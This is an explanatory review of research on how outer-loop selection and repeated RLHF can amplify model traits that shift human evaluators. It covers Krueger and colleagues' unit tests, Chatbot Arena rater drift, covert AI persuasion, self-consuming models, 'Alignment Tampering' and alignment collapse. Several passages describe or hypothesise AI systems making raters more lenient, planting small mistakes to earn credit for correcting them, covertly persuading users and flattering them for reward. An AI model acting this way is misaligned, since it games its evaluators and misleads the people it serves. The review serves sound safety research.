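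The researchers illustrate this with five learners that all cooperate until one switches to defecting. The defector earns 1/2 while the others earn 0, so the outer loop copies it over one of the cooperators. At the next step, the copy earns 1/2 because the learner it replaced had just cooperated. The original defector earns −1/2 because it had just defected, so the outer loop replaces it with a copy of the other defector, and the three cooperators survive. If one continues the example by hand, both defectors then earn −1/2 while the cooperators still earn 0, and the outer loop starts to replace the defectors.

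Correlation between successive moves can also produce cooperation without an outer loop. Krueger and colleagues ran Q-learning, which here kept a running average of the reward after each action and gave no weight to future rewards. A learner that mostly cooperates usually does so just after cooperating, so cooperation looks better on average than it would if previous moves were random. In 10 of 30 runs, the learner ended up cooperating most of the time. The researchers had given it a favourable start by inventing a memory of a bad result from defecting and setting its previous move to "cooperate". Without that start, it always learned to defect.

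### Why swapping environments worked

The researchers tried to hide the incentive again with a method they call context swapping. They ran as many copies of the environment as there were learners and moved every learner to a different copy after each step. A learner that cooperated still lost the half point, but the benefit went to the next learner in that copy.

Two learners are enough to show the effect. If each stays in its own environment, a constant cooperator earns 0 per step and a constant defector earns −1/2, so the cooperator does better. If they swap environments after every step, the cooperator always follows a defection and earns −1, while the defector always follows cooperation and earns 1/2, so the defector does better. Cooperating still creates the same later benefit, but the other learner now receives it.

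In both unit tests, swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level seen without an outer loop. The main exception was the smallest population with the shortest interval, where learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Swapping also kept every Q-learning run from settling on cooperation.

For AI assistants, the equivalent would be to rotate raters among models, so that people whom one model has made more lenient go on to rate another. This could work only if their leniency carries over to the next model. If they have become lenient only toward the first model's style, that model, or a closely related one, will benefit whenever they rate it.

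### The simulated news recommender

Krueger and colleagues then built a less abstract environment, with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step a user arrives, the recommender puts one type of article at the top, and the user clicks on something. Showing an article always increases that type of user's interest in similar ones. It also makes that type of user more or less likely to come back, depending on how much they like what they see. The recommender is a small neural network that learns to predict clicks.

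The researchers ran 20 trials with 20 recommenders each, then repeated them with the same random seeds and an outer loop that copied the most accurate recommenders over the least accurate every ten steps. Accuracy rose faster with the outer loop. The mix of users and their interests also changed faster, and interests changed more overall. After a few hundred steps, a single type of user typically made up almost the whole audience.

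Faster learning could by itself cause faster change, so the researchers also compared recommenders at the same level of accuracy. Those trained with the outer loop had changed their users more than the others had when accuracy was above 60%, and less when it was below. Krueger and colleagues conclude that only fairly strong learners can pick up the incentive. But the changes in users may partly explain the higher accuracy, because a less varied audience is easier to predict. The overall pattern also depended on the settings, and held when the user types started out about equally common and the audience changed faster than individual interests did.

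Context swapping failed here. With the outer loop, it had no notable effect on the speed or amount of change, and without the outer loop, it mainly made learning worse. The researchers suggest that it failed because the copies of the environment drift apart. In the unit tests, every copy follows the same simple rules, so a learner can move between copies and still use what it has learned. In the recommender, one copy may come to contain mostly sports fans and another mostly readers of political news, and a recommender that suits one will do badly in the other. Groups of real users also differ, so rotating them could cause the same problem.

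### From toy environments to real models

Krueger and colleagues emphasise that shift occurs in the recommender "by construction". They wrote the rule that showing an article increases interest in it, so the experiment is not evidence that real readers respond that way. The unit tests favour the effect even more. In the prisoner's-dilemma test, a learner that gives up reward receives the whole benefit, which is twice what it gave up, before its next score, and the outer loop copies its weights directly. Any of these conditions could fail in a real release process, and whether human judges change enough to matter is an empirical question.

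The experiments show that a developer can't infer how a whole training process will behave from its inner loop. Adding a step that copied the best performers reversed what many of these short-sighted learners did, even though the performance measure never changed.

It's harder to say how strong this effect would be for language models. Population-based training can compare a thousand learners every few steps, whereas a company choosing releases might compare a few candidates several times a year. Carlsmith notes that outer loops may exert much weaker pressure than gradient descent, the method used in ordinary training. He thinks the looser outer loop, in which researchers try out methods and keep what works, is generally weak enough to ignore when estimating how likely models are to scheme. The unit tests also suggest a weaker effect, since cooperation was rarer with small populations and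 long intervals. But in those tests the inner loop pushed against cooperation. If ordinary training neither rewards nor discourages a habit, or already rewards it as it may reward praise, even weak selection in the outer loop could strengthen the habit over many rounds.

*Testing for consequence-blindness in LLMs using the HI-ADS unit test*, a forum post by one of the researchers behind the original experiments, proposes giving language models the prisoner's-dilemma test but reports no results. The test evaluates learning algorithms, which start without a strategy, but a trained language model already has many. If a developer explains the game in a prompt and the model cooperates, it may only be imitating people who cooperate in such games. According to the post, it would be more informative to train the model further on the game with short-sighted rewards and see whether it still cooperates.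 Even then, a model might recognise the test, especially if the original paper was in its training data.

### Could selection favour planted mistakes?

*AI Mistake Seeding*, another forum post, applies the outer-loop argument to chatbots. The question is whether training could favour models that leave small, easily corrected mistakes in their answers and are rewarded for fixing them later. According to the post, ordinary training shouldn't do this, because the reward usually depends only on the latest response. A model might learn to correct mistakes it finds, but the earlier response that contained the mistake gets no credit for the correction.

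An outer loop could change that if models train on conversations that earlier versions of themselves produced. Suppose a model has a tendency to make small mistakes and readily correct them. If the developer uses the model to write prompts for the next round of training, those prompts will contain more small mistakes, and this tendency will have more chances to earn reward. After many rounds it could become dominant, even though selection favored a plainly helpful tendency at the start. The model would have changed the test material but not the judge's standards.

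The post presents this as a hypothesis. It also says that AI companies don't use full evolutionary training for language models because it costs too much, though it suggests that repeated training on model-written prompts might have a similar effect. The argument works only if judges value a correction more than an answer that was right from the start. Also, a tendency that corrects mistakes well but never plants any can free-ride on the planted ones, getting credit for the corrections without the penalty for the mistakes. Selection would therefore favor planting mistakes only if the tendency that plants them gets noticeably more of the later credit than its rivals do.

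## Do people's standards for judging AI change, and in which direction?

Chen and colleagues found that voters on Chatbot Arena became harder to please between May 2023 and August 2024. The assistant that makes its raters more lenient is so far only a made-up example.

### Votes on models that stayed the same

A visitor to the site types a prompt, then votes for one of the two answers, calls it a tie, or says that both are bad. Chen and colleagues kept only the votes on pairs of "frozen" models. A frozen model is either a dated version that a company publishes as fixed, such as gpt-4-0613, or a model with a single published set of weights. That left 106 models in 2,231 different pairs.

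"Both are bad" votes averaged 17.1% of the total, and for a given pair of models their share rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Differences in quality between pairs can't explain this rise, because the analysis compared each pair only with itself at other dates. Most pairs were on the site together for only a few months, so the trend combines many short, overlapping records. A simpler check also found an increase among the fourteen pairs that had at least 50 votes in each of two periods, May–October 2023 and February–August 2024. The share rose in all of them, and overall it went from 15.5% to 23.3%.

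Voters became harsher as the models improved, and the two effects roughly cancelled out in the site's overall figures. "Both are bad" made up 19.4% of all votes in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024, even though an average model from the final month would be expected to score 78% against an average model from the first.

The extra rejections replaced votes for one of the two answers, while ties stayed about as common as before. When voters picked an answer in 2024, they chose the stronger model's about two-thirds of the time, with no trend over the year. From January to mid-August, rejections rose by about 14 points, while the 95% interval for the total change in the stronger model's share was −1.9 to 1.9 points. The results for 2023 are less clear. The stronger model's share fell by as much as 9.4 points in the early months, when few people were voting on a small set of models, and only partly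 recovered.

### Ruling out other causes

According to Chen and colleagues, a voter rejects both answers when even the better one falls short of what that voter will accept. More rejections could mean that voters want more or notice more faults, but they could also mean that the answers got worse, for example because people asked harder questions. The researchers tested explanations like harder questions by repeating the analysis with adjustments, or on votes where the explanation should matter less.

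| Votes compared | Monthly rise in "both are bad" (points) |
|---|---|
| All votes on frozen pairs | 1.71 |
| Adjusted for prompt content, prompt length and number of turns | 1.57 |
| Easy, single-message prompts in English | 1.30 |
| Dated OpenAI and Anthropic versions only | 1.41 |
| Models whose answers stayed about the same length | 1.16 |
| Within periods between major changes to the voting page | 2.61 |
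| Within periods between any changes to the voting page | 1.03 |
| Same voter over time | 1.90 |
| Same voter on the same pair | 2.30 |
| First votes only, by month of arrival | 1.25 |

The public log records each prompt's language, whether it involves code or maths, and seven features related to difficulty, such as whether it needs specialist knowledge, but not the prompt itself. Adjusting for these features barely changed the result. Unrecorded differences could still matter. Chen and colleagues calculated that a rise of about 1 point a month would remain if all features of the prompts together explained five times as much of the voting as the recorded ones do, and if the unrecorded features were as closely tied to the trend as the recorded ones. Following identical prompts over time would be the best check. The closest they could get was a set of frequently recurring prompts, where the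 estimate was 1.61 but too imprecise to rule out no change.

A company can also alter how it runs a model without changing its weights, for instance by adding hidden instructions or limiting answer length. Such changes would usually affect how much the model writes. Only 8 of the 40 models checked had a stable answer length, and the rise was smaller among those 8. They were also on the site at different times from the others, so it's hard to say how much of the difference comes from how companies ran the models.

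To test whether changes to the website caused the rise in rejections, Chen and colleagues used the public history of its code, which records 56 changes to the voting page, eleven of them major. If a new layout had caused the rise, rejections should have jumped when it appeared and stayed flat until the next change. Rejections instead rose between changes, and the jumps at major changes were no larger on average than at arbitrary dates.

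The mix of voters could also have changed, perhaps from enthusiasts to sceptics. Voters appear in the log as codes based on their network addresses, so one code can represent a household or an office as well as one person. Among 24,508 codes that appeared over at least a month, votes from the same code became harsher. Comparing votes from the same code on the same pair is a stricter test, but it relies on only 11,642 votes.

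Newcomers were harsher as well. By August 2024, a person's first recorded vote was 11.6 percentage points more likely to be "both are bad" than a first vote on the same pair in May 2023. Because these were their first recorded votes on the site, newcomers probably arrived with the higher standard.

Chen and colleagues think people judge each AI system against all their past experience of AI, so better models elsewhere make an old one look worse. That seems plausible, but they had no record of which other systems the voters had used. The average quality of models on the site also rose at an almost constant rate, so anything else that grew during those months would fit the trend equally well. And voters who had just seen a strong model were no harsher in their next vote. The data show that the evaluators changed but not that model outputs caused the change, though a slow adjustment could still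 explain the trend.

### Correcting the scores with frozen models

Voters became harsher toward nearly every model, so Chen and colleagues could measure the change on some models and subtract it from the results for others. Suppose "both are bad" votes on one model's pairs rise from 15% to 23% between January and June. If they also rise by 8 percentage points on frozen pairs that don't include the model, the corrected change is zero.

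Before the correction, 17 of the 18 frozen models with enough votes appeared to have got worse, and the average rise in rejections was 1.40 points a month. After the correction, it was 0.19 points a month.

A developer could do the same by including an old, unchanged model in every round of ratings. Without one, comparing this year's candidate with last year's scores can be misleading, because rejections of the same models rise by about 21 points a year at the pace seen on Arena. Saved answers to fixed prompts would be a stricter reference, since an unchanged model still gets new prompts. Chen and colleagues also advise against discarding the uncorrected scores. If people now need more from AI, a measure of their satisfaction should reflect that.

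The correction removes only the drift that models share, so if a model had made voters more lenient toward itself, its corrected rejections would still fall over time. One of the 18 models showed a significant fall, but with that many models, this could easily be chance. Three showed a significant rise. Arena isn't a good place to look for this effect, though, because the site picks the models and hides their names, so nobody there spends months with one assistant.

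### Harsher judges can still prefer the wrong answer

On Arena, then, voters became harsher, which is the opposite of what the softening argument predicts, and the change gave no lineage a clear advantage. But this doesn't necessarily mean that they became better judges. Suppose a voter gives 75 to a polished answer that is wrong and 70 to a plain one that is right. If the voter becomes ten points harsher, the scores fall to 65 and 60, and the wrong answer still wins.

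The steady ranking can't reveal a stable bias in the voters, because Chen and colleagues worked out which model was stronger from the votes themselves. If voters overrated neat formatting throughout the period, a model with neat formatting would count as stronger than it really was, and it would keep winning at the same rate. A developer selecting on a fixed evaluator's scores would amplify this kind of bias.

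Whether accuracy improved depends partly on why people became harsher. If they started noticing more real mistakes, they became better judges in at least that respect, but they may be no better at telling good answers from bad ones if they only raised the minimum they would accept. The votes can't be used to distinguish between these causes, and Chen and colleagues suggest testing people on answers with known flaws.

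### Learning a bias from AI

When a task has a right answer, researchers can measure whether exposure to AI makes people more or less accurate. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) used two such tasks.

In one experiment, 50 people briefly saw sets of twelve faces and judged whether each set looked more sad or more happy on average. Half the sets were sadder, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. The researchers trained an image classifier on these 5,000 judgments, which then answered "more sad" about 65% of the time. The classifier had learned to rely on a small bias in noisy data. When they trained it on the correct answers instead, its bias nearly disappeared.

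Another 50 people then did the task with this classifier. On each of 300 trials they gave their own judgment, saw the classifier's, and could change their answer. Their first judgment on each trial was "more sad" 49.9% of the time before they started working with the classifier, 50.7% in the first block of trials with it, and 61.4% in the last. People who saw other people's answers instead showed no such change, though those answers were less biased than the classifier's.

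Both the answers and the belief that an AI had produced them influenced participants. When the researchers told participants that the classifier's answers came from a person, the final figure was 55.3%. When they presented human answers as an AI's, it was 54.6%.

In the other task, 120 people estimated what percentage of dots were moving to the right. They worked with several algorithms, including one that was always correct and one that overestimated by about 25 points on average. With the biased algorithm, people's own overestimate rose from 0.6 to 2.7 points, so they picked up about 8% of its bias. With the accurate algorithm, their average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 points. They thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more, but by the researchers' measures the two influenced them equally.

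A further experiment used Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator. When the researchers asked it for photos of financial managers, 85% of the results showed white men. Participants chose a white man as the person most likely to be a financial manager in 32.4% of trials before seeing these pictures and 38.2% afterwards. In a control group that saw abstract patterns, the figure went from 28.4% to 27.3%.

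These experiments show that exposure can make evaluators better or worse, depending on what they are exposed to. They also suggest how a shift could benefit the model that caused it. Someone who has learned to see faces as sadder will probably agree more often with the classifier that caused the shift. But they would also agree more often with any other model that has the same bias, so the classifier would gain an advantage only over rivals without that bias. Glickman and Sharot don't know how long the effects last.

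### Opinionated writing assistants

A similar change can happen when people write with AI. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. A third wrote unaided. The rest had an assistant based on GPT-3 that suggested how to continue their sentences. Hidden instructions made the assistant argue either that social media is good or that it is bad.

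People with an assistant were about twice as likely as the unaided group to argue the assistant's side in their posts. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote unaided. The standardised effect on attitudes was 0.22 for the favourable assistant and 0.19 for the critical one. The effect on what people wrote was larger, about 0.5, and part of it came from people in a hurry accepting suggestions. Few people noticed the slant, and even when the assistant contradicted their own view, only 30% said its suggestions were unbalanced.

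The researchers deliberately chose a strong slant to see what was possible, and measured attitudes within minutes. A follow-up, *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, reports two more experiments with 2,582 people, in which attitudes again moved toward the AI's position without most people realising it. The topics included the death penalty and standardised testing, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. A news summary, Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*, reports that the shift was roughly half a point on a five-point scale and that warnings about bias did little to reduce it.

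Wei and colleagues also cite evidence that writing with language models changes the tone, vocabulary and meaning of what people write, and makes different people's work more alike. These changes don't by themselves show that people judge writing differently, since a person may accept an assistant's phrasing to save time and still prefer their own.

Raters use their opinions to decide whether an answer is right. If an assistant has persuaded someone that social media is harmful, that person will probably give higher ratings to answers that say so. This could also benefit other models that take the same side.

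### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

Real users talk to assistants over months, and most of their conversations are unrelated to any given opinion. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, came closer to these conditions by giving 3,160 people a chatbot for eight weeks. In one group, the chatbot covertly argued against each person's existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. A second group had an ordinary chatbot, and a third had the ordinary chatbot followed by one conversation in which it openly tried to persuade them.

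The covert arguments moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question. The one open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. Eight weeks of covert persuasion had about a sixth of the effect that Jakesch and colleagues found after a few minutes of writing.

The two experiments differ in ways that could explain this. In the writing task, every suggestion was about the topic, and the survey followed almost immediately. The covert chatbot could argue only when a conversation gave it an opening, so the small effect may reflect both how rarely it could argue and how weakly people responded. A habit such as praising the user could appear in nearly every conversation, so its effects might add up faster.

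Still, the result is a reason not to estimate the effect of months of use by multiplying a short-term effect. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes a similar gap more broadly. In one test, AI systems changed people's views by about 5 points more than champion debaters and professional canvassers did, but Tadepalli finds no evidence of comparable persuasion outside such studies.

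Some opinion changes last. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), between 36% and 42% of the effect of a persuasive conversation with GPT-4o remained a month later. That might be long enough to influence the next ratings a developer collects, but the researchers had instructed the model to persuade.

Results are mixed for models that aren't told to persuade. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) found that models changed people's opinions when told to argue a side, but their ordinary informative answers had no detectable effect. The estimate was precise enough to rule out the smallest effect the researchers had decided in advance would matter. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), however, spoken conversations changed opinions even without an instruction to persuade, and the effect was larger among people who initially disagreed with the model.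 Stable Diffusion also influenced people in Glickman and Sharot's experiment without anyone asking it to. Unintended shifts therefore look possible, but a model's slant doesn't always cause one.

### Which shifts remain assumptions

Research has documented people adopting harsher standards for AI in general, and shifting their judgments or opinions toward a source they have just used. It is still an assumption that using an assistant for months makes people more lenient toward AI, or more lenient toward that assistant than toward its rivals.

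People could plausibly become more lenient in judging AI. Chen and colleagues point to an online labour market where average feedback scores rose sharply without a matching rise in quality. But those raters were judging other people's work and probably faced different pressures. Someone rating a freelancer may worry about harming that person's income, which is not a concern with a chatbot.

The closest evidence for a private shift is that people in the experiments mentioned earlier trusted a model more after it gave sycophantic answers. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI*, an article on chatbots and mental health, notes that dependence also increased. People may rate a flattering answer higher without any change in their standards, since they may have liked flattery all along. Trust is more relevant because it can carry over to the model's later answers.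 If users who trust a model check it less, its ratings will drop less for mistakes than a rival's would. To show that this happens, the experiments would need to follow the same users' ratings of both models.

Chen and colleagues propose part of a suitable test, in which people use stronger or weaker AI and then rate the same saved answers, with a follow-up to see whether the effect lasts. To detect a private shift, one that favours the assistant a person has used, researchers could randomly give people assistant A or assistant B for several months, then have everyone rate the same unlabelled answers from both. If A had made its users more lenient in general, they would rate all the answers higher than B's users would. If the shift were private, A's lead over B would be larger among A's users than among B's.

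## What happens when models are retrained on judgments they helped shape?

Raters can only judge the answers the current model writes. If the developer trains the next model on those judgments, each model influences what its successor learns, even when the raters' standards never change. Studies of this loop seem to conflict. In some, the proxy gap grows with each round of retraining, and in others it shrinks.

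### Retraining on what people pick

The image generator Midjourney produces four pictures for each request, and the user can choose one to enlarge. JourneyDB, a public dataset, collects these enlarged pictures, so a model that trains on it learns from users' choices even though nobody asked them for ratings. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) work out what happens when a model trains repeatedly on such choices.

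In their analysis, each possible output x has a reward r(x), which stands for how much users like it. A user sees several outputs and picks one, with probabilities proportional to e^r(x). The next model learns to produce outputs in the same proportions as the picks. If users choose among a very large number of outputs, one round has this effect:

new share of x = old share of x × e^r(x) / average of e^r

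Suppose 20% of the writing assistant's answers open with praise, and a user choosing between an answer with praise and one without picks the one with praise two times out of three. Then e^r is 2 for answers with praise and 1 for those without, and it averages 1.2 across all answers. The formula gives praise a new share of 0.2 × 2 / 1.2, or 33%.

Users have less influence when they see only two answers at a time. Both answers contain praise 4% of the time, and exactly one does 32% of the time. When only one does, users pick it two thirds of the time, so the share of picked answers that contain praise is 0.04 + 0.32 × 2/3, or 25%. If the developer keeps retraining on the picks, that share reaches 55% after five rounds and 88% after ten. If the praise doesn't improve people's emails, the whole rise in reward is proxy gap.

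Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of e^r, where r is the reward, keeps rising toward the highest level that the first model's outputs could reach. The guaranteed gain in each round is proportional to the variance of e^r, much as the selection term in the Price equation depends on variation. As the best-liked outputs become dominant, the variance shrinks to zero and the process stops.

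When users choose among very many outputs, t rounds of retraining on their choices produce the same model as RLHF would with its usual penalty for moving away from the starting model set to strength 1/t. The penalty therefore gets weaker with every round. This happens even though nobody in the loop trains a reward model or tells the generator to maximise anything, so a company that gives up RLHF but keeps training on its users' favourite answers is still optimising for approval.

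Selection can also change traits that nobody is judging. One experiment used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photos in ten classes such as airplanes, cats and trucks. A program that recognises the classes stood in for the user and tended to pick the generated images it was most confident about. It wasn't instructed to favour any class, but its confidence differed between classes, and the mix of classes became increasingly uneven over ten rounds. When real photos made up two-thirds of the training data, the mix stayed roughly even, and the average reward still rose for a time before levelling off.

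### When preferences move too

The reward in that analysis never changes. But exposure to AI can shift people's judgments, at least in short experiments, and Wei and colleagues add this to the loop. They describe each output by a list of features and the users by a list of preferences over those features. The reward is how well the two match. Each round then has two updates:

- new model = (1 − η) × reference data + η × picked outputs
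- new preferences = (1 − β) × old preferences + β × average features of the new model's outputs

Reference data are a fixed set of examples, such as real photos. The number η is the share of the training data that comes from users' picks, and β is how fast preferences drift. If a model trains only on users' picks and preferences stay fixed, then η = 1 and β = 0.

Drift in users' preferences can change which kind of answer wins. Suppose 80% of the assistant's answers contain praise, but users slightly prefer plain ones, by 0.1 on the reward scale, and choose among many answers. If their preferences stay fixed, the share of plain answers grows every round and is more than half after 14 rounds. If their preferences instead move a tenth of the way toward the current mix of answers each round, their preference for plain answers drops from 0.10 to 0.03 after one round, and after two rounds they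 prefer praise by 0.03. From then on, the share of plain answers shrinks. The users end up preferring an assistant they would have liked less at the start.

Wei and colleagues prove that, with training on picks alone, any output can be an endpoint where the model produces only that output and users' preferences match it exactly. The starting point determines which endpoint the system reaches. Their proof that an output will take over requires a very large head start, so it does not establish that a small lead is enough. If the outputs have no features in common, the proof covers only an output that already makes up more than 87.5% of what the model produces, and users' preferences must already be close to it.

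In the main experiment, about 10% of an image model's output initially fell in each CIFAR-10 class, and the simulated users started out preferring airplanes. In each round, the model generated 10,000 images and then trained on the 5,000 selected according to the users' preferences. After 20 rounds, more than 95% of its images were airplanes. When the users started out preferring cats, cats took over instead. Since all classes were about equally common at the start, the winning class's initial advantage came from the users' preferences.

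The drift in preferences contributed little to this result. Wei and colleagues assumed the drift and wrote it into the update rule, and no people took part. They set β to 0.01, which leaves about 82% of the original preference after 20 rounds. That preference favored airplanes, and Ferbach and colleagues had already seen airplanes take over when the preference for them was fixed. When Wei and colleagues varied β, preferences moved faster or slower, but one class still took over. The experiment therefore mainly confirms that selection can narrow what a model produces.

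Reference data prevented the takeover. With 90% real photos in each round, the classes stayed close to even for all 20 rounds, whichever class the users preferred at first. The researchers prove that with enough reference data there is only one stable outcome, and the system reaches it from any starting point. However, the proof doesn't cover this experiment, where picks made up 10% of the data, so the stability seen here is an experimental finding. Because the proof relies on worst-case bounds, at the experiment's settings it would hold only if fewer than one image in ten billion were a pick. Even if users chose much less consistently (a sharpness setting of 1 instead of 5), the limit would be only about 0.3% of the data.

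Smaller amounts of real data helped less. When half the training data was real, four classes that the researchers wanted to protect ended at between 5.9% and 7.7% of the output. A stable outcome is also only as good as the reference data. If the reference answers for a writing assistant are full of praise, mixing them into the training data will keep the assistant's answers full of praise.

### A habit that comes with good answers

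In these examples, the judge rewards the trait that spreads. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) shows that training can also amplify a trait that raters don't want, if it appears mostly in a model's better answers.

They deliberately created such a model by training Qwen2.5-7B, a small open language model, to answer prompts containing "can you" with either a good answer that mentioned "AI", whether or not it was relevant, or a poor answer that didn't. The rest was fairly ordinary RLHF, with GPT-4.1 in place of human raters. The model wrote four answers to each of 5,120 prompts, GPT-4.1 ranked them, and they trained a reward model on the best and worst of each four.

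When two answers were otherwise similar, GPT-4.1 preferred the one without the word "AI" 79.4% of the time, and human raters in a follow-up survey chose similarly. The reward model, however, preferred the one with "AI" 76.9% of the time. In 41% of its training pairs, only the better answer mentioned AI, while in 0.12% only the worse one did. Because a comparison records which answer is better but not why, the reward model learned to give credit for the word itself.

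RLHF raised the share of the model's answers that mentioned AI from about 19% to 100%. A milder method, which picks the highest-scoring of 16 answers without changing the model's weights, raised it from 20% to 60%. The answers also got better, so a developer who checked only their quality would have missed the increase in mentions of AI.

When answers that mentioned AI were only slightly better than the others, picking the best of 16 raised their share from 11% to 33%, but their share didn't rise when they were no better. The effect didn't depend on the trigger words "can you", since a model trained without that trigger showed it too.

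A better reward model didn't solve the problem. Hahm and colleagues tried four reward models from other developers, and all of them gave higher scores to answers without "AI" when the content was similar. Picking the highest-scoring answer still increased the habit of mentioning AI, because the good answers from the model that wrote them were the ones that had it. The habit could also spread through the data. When the researchers trained two ordinary models with RLHF on the biased comparisons, the share of answers mentioning AI rose from 10.0% to 21.4% in one and from 11.0% to 15.0% in the other. In terms of the earlier conditions, the benefit was partly shared, since a reward model trained to score a habit highly will reward any model that has it.

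Hahm and colleagues say that the effect doesn't require the model to know it is in training, although the word "tampering" may suggest deliberate interference. The more serious doubt is whether the effect happens outside the laboratory, because they trained the link between habit and quality into the model and leave open whether such links arise in normal training. They cite research in which reward models trained to prefer truthful statements also showed a political bias, which suggests that desirable and undesirable traits can occur together.

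### Retraining the reward model

Developers often repeat the whole procedure. They collect new comparisons of the current model's answers, retrain the reward model on them, and then train the language model again. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, argue that repeating the procedure can fail even though raters see whatever trick the model has picked up and can mark it down.

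Training raises the reward model's score whether the gain comes from true value or from error, so it pushes the language model toward answers that the reward model overrates. New comparisons then correct the error for those answers, but by then the language model may be producing other overrated answers that were rare in the reward model's training data. If the corrections keep arriving too late, the language model can settle on poor answers that score well. Gauthier and colleagues call this alignment collapse.

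They trace the problem to short-sightedness. Standard training treats the reward model as fixed, although the answers it encourages will soon become the reward model's training data. The researchers calculate how the training objective would change if it took this into account. In a simplified form, the corrected reward for one answer is:

corrected reward = r − γ × (r − U) × s

Here r is the reward model's score, U is the answer's true value, s measures how much the score would change if the reward model were trained on that answer, and γ sets the strength of the correction. Suppose one answer scores 9 but is worth 6, and another scores 7 and is worth 7. Standard training favors the first. If γ × s is 1, the corrected rewards are 6 and 7, so training favors the second.

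A developer who knew U wouldn't need a reward model, so the researchers also propose a version that estimates the error. If retraining the reward model has just lowered an answer's score from 9.5 to 9, this version treats 9 as still too high. In their language-model experiment, the estimate had the right sign about 93% of the time.

This remedy makes training take account of later rewards, which Krueger and colleagues counted as a failure in their unit tests. Whether it helps depends on how the evaluator changes. Gauthier and colleagues assume that new labels reflect true value, so an overrated answer will lose its undeserved credit later, and a far-sighted learner has a reason to avoid it. If praise instead made raters more lenient, later labels would be higher, and a far-sighted learner would have a reason to give praise.

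The researchers first tested the idea in a simulation where each "answer" is a point in a ten-dimensional space and one point is best. With standard retraining, the learner approached the best point and then drifted away, while the corrected version reached it. But other changes worked nearly as well. This collapse largely disappeared when the reward model's layers had 256 units instead of 32. Standard retraining also came close to the best point when the reward model learned from all past data instead of only the latest 50 samples. The collapse in this simulation therefore seems to depend on a reward model that is too small or trained on too little of the past data.

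They also ran 500 rounds of retraining on a small Llama model and compared the resulting models on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. Another AI model judged the answers. The version that used the true preferences beat standard retraining on 440 questions and lost on 256. The version that estimated the error won on 242 and lost on 201, with 374 ties. The second comparison is fairer, because the first version was trained using the true preferences, which standard retraining lacked when choosing answers. They did only one training run for each method, and the "true" preferences came from another small language model.

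### When fresh labels narrow the gap

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, found that repeated retraining mostly helps. They simulated four rounds with small open models. A fixed reward model, a hundred times larger than the reward models being trained, supplied the labels and served as the standard for true quality. In the first round, it gave very low scores to models that had moved far from their starting point, while their own reward model still scored them highly. The difference between the two scores shrank with each round. The gains became small after about three rounds, and a little over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

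Retraining worked best when the researchers pooled the comparisons from all rounds and restarted the language model from its original version each time. When they kept training the latest model, it over-optimised again in the second round and never recovered, with its average true score no higher than zero in the third and fourth rounds. Models trained on the same kind of data but restarted from the original version improved every round.

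Much of this comes from what a model inherits. If it continues from its predecessor's weights, it starts with the predecessor's bad habits, and training with the new reward model has to remove them. A model that starts again from the original version inherits only what it learns from the comparisons. In the Price equation, restarting makes the transmission term negative.

Much of the apparent conflict with Gauthier and colleagues comes from these choices. In their simulation, the learner continued from where it had stopped, and the reward model relied mostly on recent data. Both studies found that keeping all the old data helps.

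The source of the error also affects what fresh labels can fix. Suppose an answer is worth 70, raters give it 74, and the reward model predicts 80. The proxy gap of 10 is made up of 6 points of reward model error and 4 points of rater error. New ratings can remove the 6 points, but they will repeat the other 4. Wolf and colleagues used labels that were correct by definition, so their experiments had no rater error to repeat. Their results show that a reward model can get closer to its raters, but they don't show that the raters are right.

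Hahm and colleagues' repeated training is a harder test, because the unwanted habit, mentioning AI, was correlated with real quality. They also pooled the data and restarted from the initial model. The habit spread about as fast in the second and third rounds as in the first, more slowly in the fourth, and much less in the fifth. By then, nearly every new answer mentioned AI, so most new comparisons were between two answers that both did, and these didn't train the reward model to favor the habit any further. But the answers' quality also improved more slowly in the fifth round, because the habit and quality were still correlated in the training data.

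Retraining is therefore most likely to narrow the gap when raters judge the current model's answers accurately, the reward model is large enough and keeps the older comparisons, and new models don't inherit the last one's habits. It's more likely to widen the gap when raters overvalue some trait, because each round passes on their error and selects for it again. If raters also come to like that trait more as they see more of it, the error will grow. None of these experiments tested whether this happens in people. The labels came from models that didn't change or, in Wei and colleagues' work, from simulated users whose drift followed an equation.

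### Do raters teach models to flatter?

The size of the raters' error is partly known for sycophancy. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) measured how strongly each answer agreed with the user in three collections of human comparisons. In HH-RLHF, where paid workers choose the more helpful answer, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%. In the rest, both answers agreed with the user equally. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, 8.6 in votes from Chatbot Arena, and only 1.5 in Community Alignment, a dataset with raters from five countries.

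Agreement isn't always a fault, and some of the largest differences occurred where the user was right. But when users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment raters slightly favoured the less agreeable one. Who the raters are and what the developer asks them to judge may therefore matter as much as any general human preference for flattery.

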